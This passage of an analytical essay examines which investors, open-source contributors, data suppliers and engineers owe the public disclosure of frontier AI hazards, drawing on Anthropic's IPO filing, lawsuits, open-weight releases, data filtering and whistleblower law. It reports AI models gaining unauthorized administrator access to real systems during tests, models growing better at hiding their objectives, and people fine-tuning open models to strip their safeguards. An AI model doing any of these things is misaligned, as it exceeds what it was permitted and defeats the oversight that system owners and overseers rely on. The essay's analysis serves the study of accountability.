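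| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

An index fund that bought a tenth of all the Class A shares would have about 5% of the vote. Even if every other Class A holder voted with it, the founders' single share would outvote them. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The main exception is when most of the founders can't agree, in which case their share follows the split among Class A votes.

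Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trustees have no financial stake but more say than Google over who sits on the board.

Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they don't vote on models or choose training data. Although the founders' votes protect their position, Dario and Daniela Amodei have design control over Mythos because they run the company as chief executive and president.

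### Whether investors are creators

One argument for treating investors as creators is that they know what their money is for. Firms that train models spend most of it on computing, so a large investor can be fairly sure it is paying for the next model. Some funders also try to set conditions. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and says he did so on the condition that it remain a nonprofit and be open source. A funder who could enforce the open-source condition would have some design control, because he would be deciding how the company released its models. A funder who sets no conditions has no such control, even if all the money goes to training.

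Large investors may also see risk information that the public doesn't. An investor who reads an alarming test result might be obliged to speak up, but reading it doesn't make the investor a creator of the hazard, just as a neighbor who overhears that a car has bad brakes doesn't become the person who lent the car. Sharing the founders' aim of building a capable model doesn't make an investor a creator either, because that aim isn't wrongful.

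Investors can reply that their money was replaceable. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion of it. People who bought shares in November didn't make the first Mythos possible, since Anthropic had trained it by April. The reply is weaker for those who backed the company when it was small and had fewer offers.

A company is also a separate legal person that owns its models and owes its own debts, and shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a parent company isn't liable for pollution at its subsidiary's plant merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary, but that it is liable if it ran the polluting operations itself. A similar line makes sense for AI. Owning part of a training firm wouldn't make an investor a creator, but directing its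 training or releases would.

The best objection to counting investors as creators is that shareholders lack design control. A Class A holder who wants Anthropic to withhold a model can write a letter or sell her shares, but selling them doesn't change the model. This objection applies to nearly everyone in the table, though not to founders who run the company, and it might not apply to a strategic investor that can block a release.

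### Profiting without contributing

Some people think investors owe something simply because they profit. Suppose the pension saver's fund bought its Anthropic shares from another investor, and her holding then rises by $1,000 because Mythos is so good at finding software flaws. She gave the company nothing and made no decisions. According to the beneficiary argument, she still has duties to the people the model endangers, because her gain and their danger come from the same ability. The political philosopher Daniel Butt has defended a related view, that people who benefit from an injustice they didn't commit can owe its victims compensation. He argues partly that it is hard to condemn a wrong sincerely while keeping what one gained from it.

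The main objection is that profit doesn't connect the saver to the victims in the right way. Imagine that her neighbor wins $1,000 in a lottery. Both women were lucky, neither endangered the banks, and either could afford to help. If only the saver has to pay, something other than her good luck must explain why.

A defender could answer that the lottery prize didn't come from putting anyone in danger. This answer is most convincing for stolen goods, where the beneficiary has what the victim lost. But the saver's $1,000 reflects what other investors will pay for the shares, and the banks haven't lost it. If Anthropic was careful, she may also not have benefited from any wrong.

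Even if the beneficiary argument succeeds, it supports only a duty to pay. The saver could hand over her $1,000, but she has no information to give the banks.

### When people sue investors

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors in San Francisco that December. *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (Axios, 2025) describes the suit as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that Altman overrode safety objections and that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT while knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short.

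If that is true, Microsoft shared control of the design, and the size of its stake in OpenAI would matter little. It is much less clear what the unnamed investors are supposed to have done. Plaintiffs in California often list "Doe" defendants to keep a place for people they hope to identify later. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in another suit against OpenAI, lists ten Doe investors and ten Doe employees, but not Microsoft.

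The Adams case has made little progress. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate twelve wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The coordination order from the Superior Court of California (2026) lists the Adams suit but is procedural and doesn't address whether Microsoft or any other investor could be liable. Soelberg's own estate has a separate federal suit, which alleges defective design and failure to warn. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* reports that a judge let that suit go ahead in April.

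Musk's suit against OpenAI got further, but it was about a charity, not safety. He alleged that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission by turning itself into a business, and that Microsoft had helped. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims that Microsoft had interfered with a contract and unjustly enriched itself. She sent the aiding and abetting claim to trial because there was considerable evidence that Microsoft had "actual knowledge beyond vague suspicion of wrongdoing", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

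The judge dismissed the enrichment claim because Musk had neither something close to a contract with Microsoft nor evidence that Microsoft was keeping any benefit unjustly. Her reasoning bears on the beneficiary argument, since in that court, at least, profiting from a company accused of wrongdoing was not enough to sustain the claim.

In May an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury therefore never reached the question of Microsoft's help. The judge dismissed the claims the same day, and Fortune (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Microsoft won because Musk sued too late, a defense that wouldn't help an investor sued in time.

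In December 2018 the tobacco company Altria bought 35% of the e-cigarette maker Juul for $12.8 billion. Plaintiffs who accused Juul of addicting teenagers then sued Altria too, alleging that it had helped Juul with marketing, shelf space in shops and dealings with regulators. Minnesota's case went to trial in 2023, and the two companies settled it for $60.5 million before a verdict. In May 2023 Altria announced that it would pay $235 million to resolve at least 6,000 cases, while maintaining that the claims had no merit.

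Altria's payments show that an investor can face large claims when it also helps to sell the product. The settlements didn't decide whether owning the shares would have been enough, and the judge in *Garcia* didn't rely on Google's convertible note either.

In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other groups sued five companies to stop them from developing frontier AI. The groups did not sue anyone as an investor, and Google is a defendant because it makes such models itself. However, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites what Anthropic told its investors in an amended share-offering document from the same week as the lawsuit.

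### What a training firm tells investors

US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose the material risks of buying them. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers can sue over a misleading omission, so lawyers have good reason to list almost every risk.

Anthropic warned investors that, without enough safeguards, advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the passage more fully. The company said its models were getting better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are might decline as a result. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might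 be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

Some of the disclosures describe past incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. A bank's security staff would learn more from this incident than from general warnings about extinction.

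The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, against 15,600 in Meta's offering document. Mowshowitz still thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger, and complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company covers AI's risks to its shareholders but not to everyone else. For example, the filing never mentions that people may lose skills by relying on AI. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement".

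His objection follows from the legal test. A break-in that costs a small bank $5 million could ruin the bank, but $5 million is about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter. Unless the break-in also threatened Anthropic's reputation or future sales, a reasonable investor might not care.

### Investors who know more than the public

Anyone can read the offering documents, so an investor has something to pass on only if it learned more in private. While Anthropic was a private company, it could brief its largest investors in confidence. Now that its shares trade publicly, the federal Regulation FD generally stops it from giving important information to selected shareholders unless it also publishes it or they agree to keep it confidential.

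Suppose Google agrees, and then learns that Mythos has got into a bank. If Google sold its shares before the news came out, it would probably be guilty of insider trading. If it kept its shares and said nothing, it would break neither rule. Both rules exist to protect people who trade the shares, and the bank isn't trading them.

Google would still have a fairly strong knower's duty to warn, because it would have the two things Bachar looks for, credible nonpublic information and a special position. It would also be making money from its silence, since the news might lower the share price, and that makes the silence harder to excuse. But unlike a creator, it would not have to test Mythos itself.

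If investors had to report what they hear to a regulator, training firms might tell them less, and investors can't press a firm to fix problems they don't know about. Giving investors the same kind of deadline as suppliers would reduce this problem, because investors would go to a regulator only after the firm had ignored a warning.

Putting the duty on the training firm would be simpler. Whenever a firm told an investor about a serious danger, it would also have to tell the people exposed to that danger. The bank would then get the warning even if Google was unwilling to pass it on.

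## Open-source researchers and data suppliers

An investor in Anthropic chooses which company to support, but a programmer who posts code on the internet makes it available to Anthropic, its rivals, weather services and criminals, and may never find out which of them used it. People call this open source, but they use the same term for four acts that carry quite different duties.

Some researchers publish general methods, as the Google researchers did with the transformer. Others maintain general software, such as the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program for giving models standard tests. People also release the weights, or parameters, of trained models so that anyone can download and run them. Others can then modify the weights, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples.

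### Releasing the weights

Anyone who trains a frontier model and releases its weights counts as a training firm. They decided what the model would be like and chose to give it away, and releasing it for free doesn't make it less dangerous. Z.ai, the Chinese company that made GLM-5.2, therefore has the same creator-level disclosure duty for that model as Anthropic has for Mythos. A group of volunteers would have the same duty if they could afford to train such a model.

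Releasing a model openly limits what the firm can do about it afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's own servers, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working and people could pass them on. Users can also switch off any filters that come with an open model, and the firm can't see what they do with it.

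In the example of the borrowed car, Mel can phone Fielding about the brakes. A firm that has released a model's weights may have thousands of users and no list of them, so it can only publish a warning about a defect. It still owes them that warning, but it should have tested the model much more carefully before releasing the weights.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, because anyone could modify the model. They trained it on tasks related to biological threats, with web access, and on hacking contests. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level for biological risk. The public would have learned much less from testing only the safeguarded version, since Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open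 text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Releasing a model's weights also lets outsiders run tests that only the firm could run before. CAISI, a US government testing body, concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model when it came out, though well below those of the best closed American models. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Because the weights were public, neither organization needed Z.ai to give it access. But tests that start after the release are too late to stop it, so the firm can't leave testing to outsiders.

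### Marginal risk

Firms that release weights often reply that they added little to what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the added danger marginal risk, defined as the extent to which open models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already pose. If an open model gives accurate facts about a pathogen that are already on Wikipedia, those answers carry almost no marginal risk, even if they look alarming.

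To estimate marginal risk, an analyst would identify the threat and who might carry it out, then establish what risk and defenses would exist without open models. The analyst would then look for evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily society could defend itself, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own analyses, they found considerable marginal risk from nonconsensual sexual images of real people, because users could tune open image models to a particular person and run them on a laptop. They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, since they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model.

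That was in February 2024, and the finding about software flaws is now mainly of historical interest. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on the institute's cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

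Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the fall of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had since reached that level, and little seemed to have changed in the month after its release. A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it. He describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, so he thinks finding a flaw is only one step toward doing harm.

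Black October doesn't settle the question, because defenders also search for flaws, and closed models find them too. A proper estimate would compare what attackers did with open models to what they could have done without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) criticizes most evaluations for still not making this comparison systematically.

Even an accurate measure of marginal risk can hide the combined risk of several releases. Suppose five firms release open models one after another, and each release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack on a bank by one percentage point. Each firm can truthfully say that it added only one point, but together they added five. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that small increases in marginal risk can add up. And if two firms release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can cite the other's release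 to claim that its own marginal risk is zero. This is a version of the replaceability defense, and it fails for the same reason, which is that each firm still made its model. A low marginal risk may still be a good argument for allowing a release.

Marginal risk is more useful for deciding what a firm should disclose. Banks already know that AI can find flaws in software, but they need to know when people nobody is monitoring will be able to find them as well as Mythos can. If open models remain four to seven months behind, a closed firm's test results in April are a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download by the autumn. A firm that hides an alarming result therefore leaves banks less time to prepare.

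### Methods, software and modified models

Someone who publishes a general method doesn't control the design of the models that others build with it. The method is a general input, and its author has little left to reveal about it once it is published. The judge in *Garcia* took a similar view of technology that Google had made public. A method with a dangerous purpose, however, is a specific input. If a paper explains how to strip a model's safeguards, its author should expect readers to use it for that.

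People who maintain free software are in much the same position, except that they keep hearing from its users. If a testing program has a fault that lets a model reach the internet, somebody may report it to the maintainers before any training firm notices. They should then fix the fault and announce it, as careful programmers already do. This duty covers only their own software, and they can't be expected to find out what every model it is used on can do.

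People who modify released weights decide what the new version will be like and whether to share it. This control over the design makes them creators of the danger that the new version adds. Someone who fine-tunes a model on records of real break-ins adds to a dangerous ability. Someone who only removes the model's refusals usually uncovers an ability that the original firm put there, but still adds danger by removing a safeguard. The new European liability rules similarly treat anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer.

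Some people weaken safeguards without meaning to. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that one well-regarded type of safeguard quickly stopped working when models were fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records might accidentally do the same. Treating the hospital like someone who sells a hacking tool would be unfair, but it "should realize" the risk, in the words of section 321, and should test its version before sharing it.

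Replaceability matters little for any of these people. Fine-tuning is cheap enough that somebody else could usually have produced a given modified model, but that is no defense for a person who has already published one. The question of replaceability is more interesting for researchers who developed important methods, and two of them have answered it publicly.

### Christiano and Hinton on their own work

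Starting in 2017, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give answers they would judge favorably. RLHF helped turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Christiano saw it as a first step toward AI that reliably does what people want. In a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he answered critics who thought the work had done more harm than good.

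The critics argued that RLHF had made AI more useful and profitable, and so had hastened the development of dangerous abilities. Christiano replied that RLHF had not yet mattered much to AI companies' revenue, that training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

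A commenter thought this was far too low, estimating that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research and that most of that success came from RLHF. The person who replied noted that, on the commenter's own figures, total investment in AI might be $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add only 2% to 5%. They put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Much of the disagreement was about whether people liked ChatGPT because of RLHF or because it was free and easy to use, and nobody can test how it would have done in 2022 without RLHF.

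Another commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have arrived anyway too, so the work did no net good. Someone in the thread replied that doing things sooner matters. That seems right, but it applies equally to harm, so a researcher who takes credit for bringing a benefit forward can't dismiss a danger by saying it would have come later.

Even if we knew the true figure, it would measure only causal contribution, and a bank couldn't act on learning that Christiano brought AI closer by four days. A method's inventor may know better than other people how it fails. Christiano wrote that RLHF can stop a model from doing things that look bad but may miss bad things that look fine. Anyone who trusts a well-behaved assistant should know this. With that warning, he disclosed about as much as one can reasonably ask of the inventor of a general method.

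Much of modern AI builds on Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks, which goes back to 1972. Google bought his company for $44 million in 2013. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he partly regretted his life's work. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*).

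Hinton seems to have thought of this as consolation more than justification, and he didn't treat it as a reason to keep quiet. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he explained on Twitter that he had left so he could discuss the dangers without considering how this affected Google. He warned about fake images and text, lost jobs and malicious users, but said that Google had acted very responsibly. These dangers were already public knowledge, and his judgment of them carried weight because of his reputation, not because he had seen a hidden test result. A knower's duty to warn might well require him to share that judgment, but it wouldn't require him to test Google's models from home.

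### Four kinds of data supplier

Hopkins and colleagues observe that data suppliers have significant indirect influence on AI systems, whether or not they are directly involved with the models. The suppliers have very little in common.

| Supplier | Did it choose to contribute? | Did it make the data for a dangerous ability? | What can it see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writer whose text a firm copies without consent | No | Almost never | Her own text |
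| The compiler of a web archive | Yes, by giving it to everyone | No | The archive, though it is too big to read |
| A paid annotator | Yes, but perhaps without knowing for which model | Sometimes, on instructions | The tasks and the instructions |
| A company that sells expert data or exercises | Yes, for a particular buyer | Sometimes | Which abilities its buyers want |

The writer is the easiest case, because she didn't know she was contributing, and on Lepora and Goodin's account an involuntary contribution deserves no blame. If she published working instructions for a weapon, she should answer for that, whether or not a model was ever trained on them.

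A dataset compiler chooses to collect the text but rarely has a single use in mind. It also decides what to leave out, so it is fair to question the quality of its filters. An annotator has much less say, because the firm or a contractor writes the instructions. Someone who spends a month grading answers about how to disable a bank's alarms might reasonably ask what the answers are for, but he doesn't decide which abilities the model will have, and he could lose his job for asking.

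The company that sells expert data for a specific ability comes closest to being a creator. It knows the data's purpose because the buyer is paying for that ability. How close it comes depends partly on how much the data's content determines what a model can do.

### Removing the hazard from the data

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, compared several language models trained from scratch, some of them on data without documents on dangerous topics in biology. All the models had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For safety, the tests covered related knowledge that is harmless in itself.

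The filter began with a list of terms drawn from 24,453 scientific documents. In its strongest form, it discarded any document containing at least two terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder form also used a small language model in the last stage to check the flagged documents, and kept those that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

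Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that models could guess from the answers alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on these harder questions, and their general knowledge didn't suffer.

They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models given safeguards only after training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, for example through a web search. No defense in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting such information in the prompt.

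These were small models, but filtering may work even better on larger ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

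Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that another team's filter was ineffective on gpt-oss, and that filtering doesn't reliably prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defense in cybersecurity, since both require much the same knowledge. So there is good evidence that data content shapes biological hazards, but less evidence that it shapes cybersecurity hazards.

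The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment were trained with nearly the same amount of computing, but one had the dangerous knowledge and another mostly lacked it. That is a reason to regard data as closer to the hazard than chips are. But it was the people training the models who varied the data. If a firm can remove much of a hazard using 1% of its computing budget, it has little excuse for not knowing what was in its data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several firms mentioned such filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked.

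A single writer's share of this must be tiny, since removing one document out of 24,453 would surely change nothing. The experiment suggests that a specialist company's share is larger. The makers of the data and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used reported spending over $200,000 on them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good data may be the main obstacle for someone trying to restore what a filter took out, because the computing costs little by comparison. A company that sells such data is supplying the scarce ingredient and knows what it is for. As a precaution, O'Brien's team did not publish the documents that its filter had removed.

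### The LAION-5B recall

LAION-5B was a public list of about 5.85 billion links to images, with accompanying text. LAION, a German nonprofit, took the links from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and ran its own filters for illegal content before publishing them (LAION, 2023). Parts of the list were used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, searched the list for child sexual abuse material. It compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and used classifiers and searches for similar images to find others. According to 404 Media, the study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties confirmed 1,008.

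LAION took the list down on December 19, 2023, and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. The following August, it published a corrected version (LAION, 2024). It had compared the list with more than 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images and links from two child-protection organizations, as well as others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. People with older copies could clean them by removing every entry missing from the new version. There were tens of millions of these entries, most of them harmless, so the process wouldn't reveal which links were illegal.

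As a supplier, LAION responded well to the defect. It withdrew the product within a day of learning about the study, told users what to do and followed up with a repair. But it was an overstatement to call 2,236 an upper limit on links to such material. The comparison could find only images that somebody had already identified, so the figure is a limit on links to known material.

LAION's record on investigating beforehand is weaker. In early 2023, it computed a fingerprint for every image to stop people from slipping false images into the list. If it had obtained the child-protection organizations' lists then, it could probably have found many of the links itself. It now recommends that anyone who builds such a dataset do this.

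LAION complains that it heard about the study from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, since nobody else could take the list down so quickly. But a private warning would not have been enough, because LAION didn't know who had copies of the list.

It couldn't repair the models either. Thiel's study recommended that companies stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway, a company that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed that model from the hosting site Hugging Face about eight months after the study. By then anyone who wanted the model could have kept a copy. Only the training firms could have acted sooner, by checking the list before they used it. They could have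 done so because the list was public, which is also why Thiel was able to check it. If a firm had gathered the same links in secret, no outsider could have checked them.

### Who knows something the training firm does not

Most open-source researchers and data suppliers cannot tell a firm anything new about the model it trains. Writers know their own text, which the firm already has. Researchers know the weaknesses of their methods, but have usually published those weaknesses. Annotators know what the firm asked them to do, which the firm also knows.

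Information that the firm already has may still be new to the public, though. If a firm says that it has never trained its model to attack banks, an annotator who has spent months grading such attacks knows that this is false. He didn't create the hazard and has no duty to investigate it, but he may be one of the few outsiders who can disprove the firm's statement. A confidentiality agreement could prevent him from doing so.

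Dataset compilers, software maintainers and people who modify open models can each learn things that a training firm has missed. LAION could tell firms what it learns about its own list, and a maintainer could report a fault in the firms' testing software. Someone who modifies an open model may discover how little work it takes to remove the safeguards, which the original firm should want to know before it releases its next model. Each can report what they find without knowing much about the rest of the model.

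A company that sells expert data may know more about what AI firms are training for than any one of those firms can. Suppose a contractor sells four firms exercises in breaking into banking software. Only the contractor knows that all four are training for the same ability, and that one of them has just ordered ten times as many exercises as the others. Its contracts probably forbid it to tell anyone. A regulator could ask it for the totals without the customers' names, and the banks would then know to expect four such models instead of one.

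## Individual engineers

An outside annotator who grades attacks on banks sees only a small part of a model. The firm's own engineers see far more, and they can't say that somebody else built the model, because a company builds things only through its staff. If the firm has a creator's duty to disclose hazards to the public, its engineers might have the same duty, a smaller one of their own, or only a duty to tell their manager.

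Suppose Fielding gets the car from a rental company rather than from Mel, and a mechanic there hears that the brakes felt sluggish. The company has to warn Fielding, and the mechanic has normally done his part once he tells the manager. But if he comes in on Saturday morning and finds that nobody has called Fielding, he should call him himself, since he has the number too.

Under the US Third Restatement of Agency, an employee who fails to carry out a duty the company owes to outsiders is generally liable only to the company, unless he owed those outsiders a duty himself. If an engineer at Anthropic skips a test and banks are harmed as a result, their complaint is generally against Anthropic.

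It seems reasonable to hold each employee morally responsible for getting what he knows to somebody who can and will act on it. That is usually a manager, or the board or a regulator if the manager does nothing. Making every employee owe the whole duty would be too much, since few of them could test Mythos alone. But an employee should not be allowed to stop at an internal report, because the manager who receives it may want to bury it.

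### Four jobs at a training firm

How much more an employee owes depends on the job. The four questions for contributors have very different answers for a founder who runs the firm, a researcher in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), a safety researcher who looks for dangers and tries to train them out, and a facilities engineer who keeps the power and cooling running.

| | Founder | Pretraining researcher | Safety researcher | Facilities engineer |
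|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design control | Yes, over training and release | A little, over methods | Some, if her results can stop a release | None |
| Work aimed at a dangerous ability | Only if he orders it | Rarely, since pretraining improves most abilities at once | Usually aimed at reducing it | No |
| Knows what the public can't | Whatever the staff tell him | How capable the next model will probably be | What the model did in tests, and how well the safeguards held | When large runs start and stop |
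| Hard to replace | Very | Fairly | Fairly | Less so |

The founder must personally see that the firm does its duty, because he can order the tests and the warning. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a grocery chain's president over rats in the company's Baltimore warehouse. He had told subordinates to deal with the problem, but it continued, and he had the authority to correct it. The case concerned food law, and the court in *Garcia* never decided whether Character.AI's founders were liable. But the moral point applies to AI, because someone who can fix a problem remains responsible for it after delegating it.

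The pretraining researcher knowingly helps create the hazard. She doesn't decide whether the model goes on sale, so her duty covers only her own part of the work. If a change she made gives the model an ability nobody expected, she should investigate and tell the people who run the tests. The facilities engineer has no duty to investigate, but if he sees machines still running after the firm says it has stopped training, he should report it, as a cloud host should.

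### Facts that nobody in the firm has put together

One engineer knows that the test used to clear a model ran without internet access. Another knows that the model breaks into systems mostly by looking up their known flaws online. Together they could work out that the test result is worthless, but they have never met, so no one at the firm recognizes the danger even though its staff collectively have all the facts.

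A US appeals court faced a similar problem in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, and a customer kept withdrawing more than that by presenting several smaller checks at once. The court approved an instruction that let the jury add together what different employees knew, because otherwise a company could avoid knowing things by dividing up its work. Later courts have been reluctant to use the same method to prove that a company meant to do wrong.

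An employee can also know something that the firm, in practice, does not. The law often treats a company as knowing what its staff learn in their jobs, even if they tell nobody, but no manager can act on a worry that an engineer keeps to himself. Some of what employees know never enters the company's records, such as what senior people say about the danger over lunch.

### The professional codes

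The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM)'s 2018 code of ethics requires members to report signs of risks in a system that might result in harm. Under the code, members may need to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing. The code also warns that careless reporting can do harm, so members should assess the situation first. They must keep confidences unless the information is evidence of a violation of the law or the code, and then disclose it only to the appropriate authorities.

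The IEEE, a large professional association of engineers, asks its members to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment, but it doesn't specify whom they should tell.

Both codes reject the attitude that Widder and Nafus found among AI engineers, that harm is someone else's responsibility. But the codes bind only members, and the worst penalty is expulsion. In the United States, a civil engineer who approves plans for a public bridge normally needs a state license and can lose it. Nobody needs a license to train a frontier model, so an expelled ACM member could keep doing the same work. Neither code can stop a firm from firing an engineer who follows it, but the engineer can at least show it to a manager as evidence that raising the alarm is normal professional conduct.

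### Secrets and shares

Engineers at training firms sign confidentiality agreements, and much of what they know is also a trade secret. A 2016 federal law protects people who give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect engineers who report a danger that breaks no law, or who tell the bank directly.

Equity (shares in the company, or rights to them) can keep people quiet too. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after a public outcry. Equity has a milder effect even without such an agreement, since an engineer whose savings are mostly in her employer's shares loses money if her warning alarms investors.

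### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 imposes disclosure duties on companies and limits what they can do to silence staff. It protects any "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The protection does not extend to reports to the press or banks. A firm may not punish employees for a protected report or forbid it by contract.

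The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A safety researcher who learns that thieves could use her firm's model to steal $5 million from a bank gets no special protection for reporting it, because the sum is too small and people would be directing the attack.

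LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the definition of a covered employee unclear. It might include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. It surely covers safety researchers but may well exclude pretraining researchers, who are often the first to see what a new model can do. Employees outside the definition can still report violations of the law, including SB 53 itself, under California's general whistleblower statute. Contractors usually can't rely on either law, even though firms often hire them to test models for dangers.

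SB 53 also requires large firms to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The firm must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and must share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the firm must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That rule probably matters more than the state's fine for retaliation, which LawAI puts at no more than $10,000 per violation.

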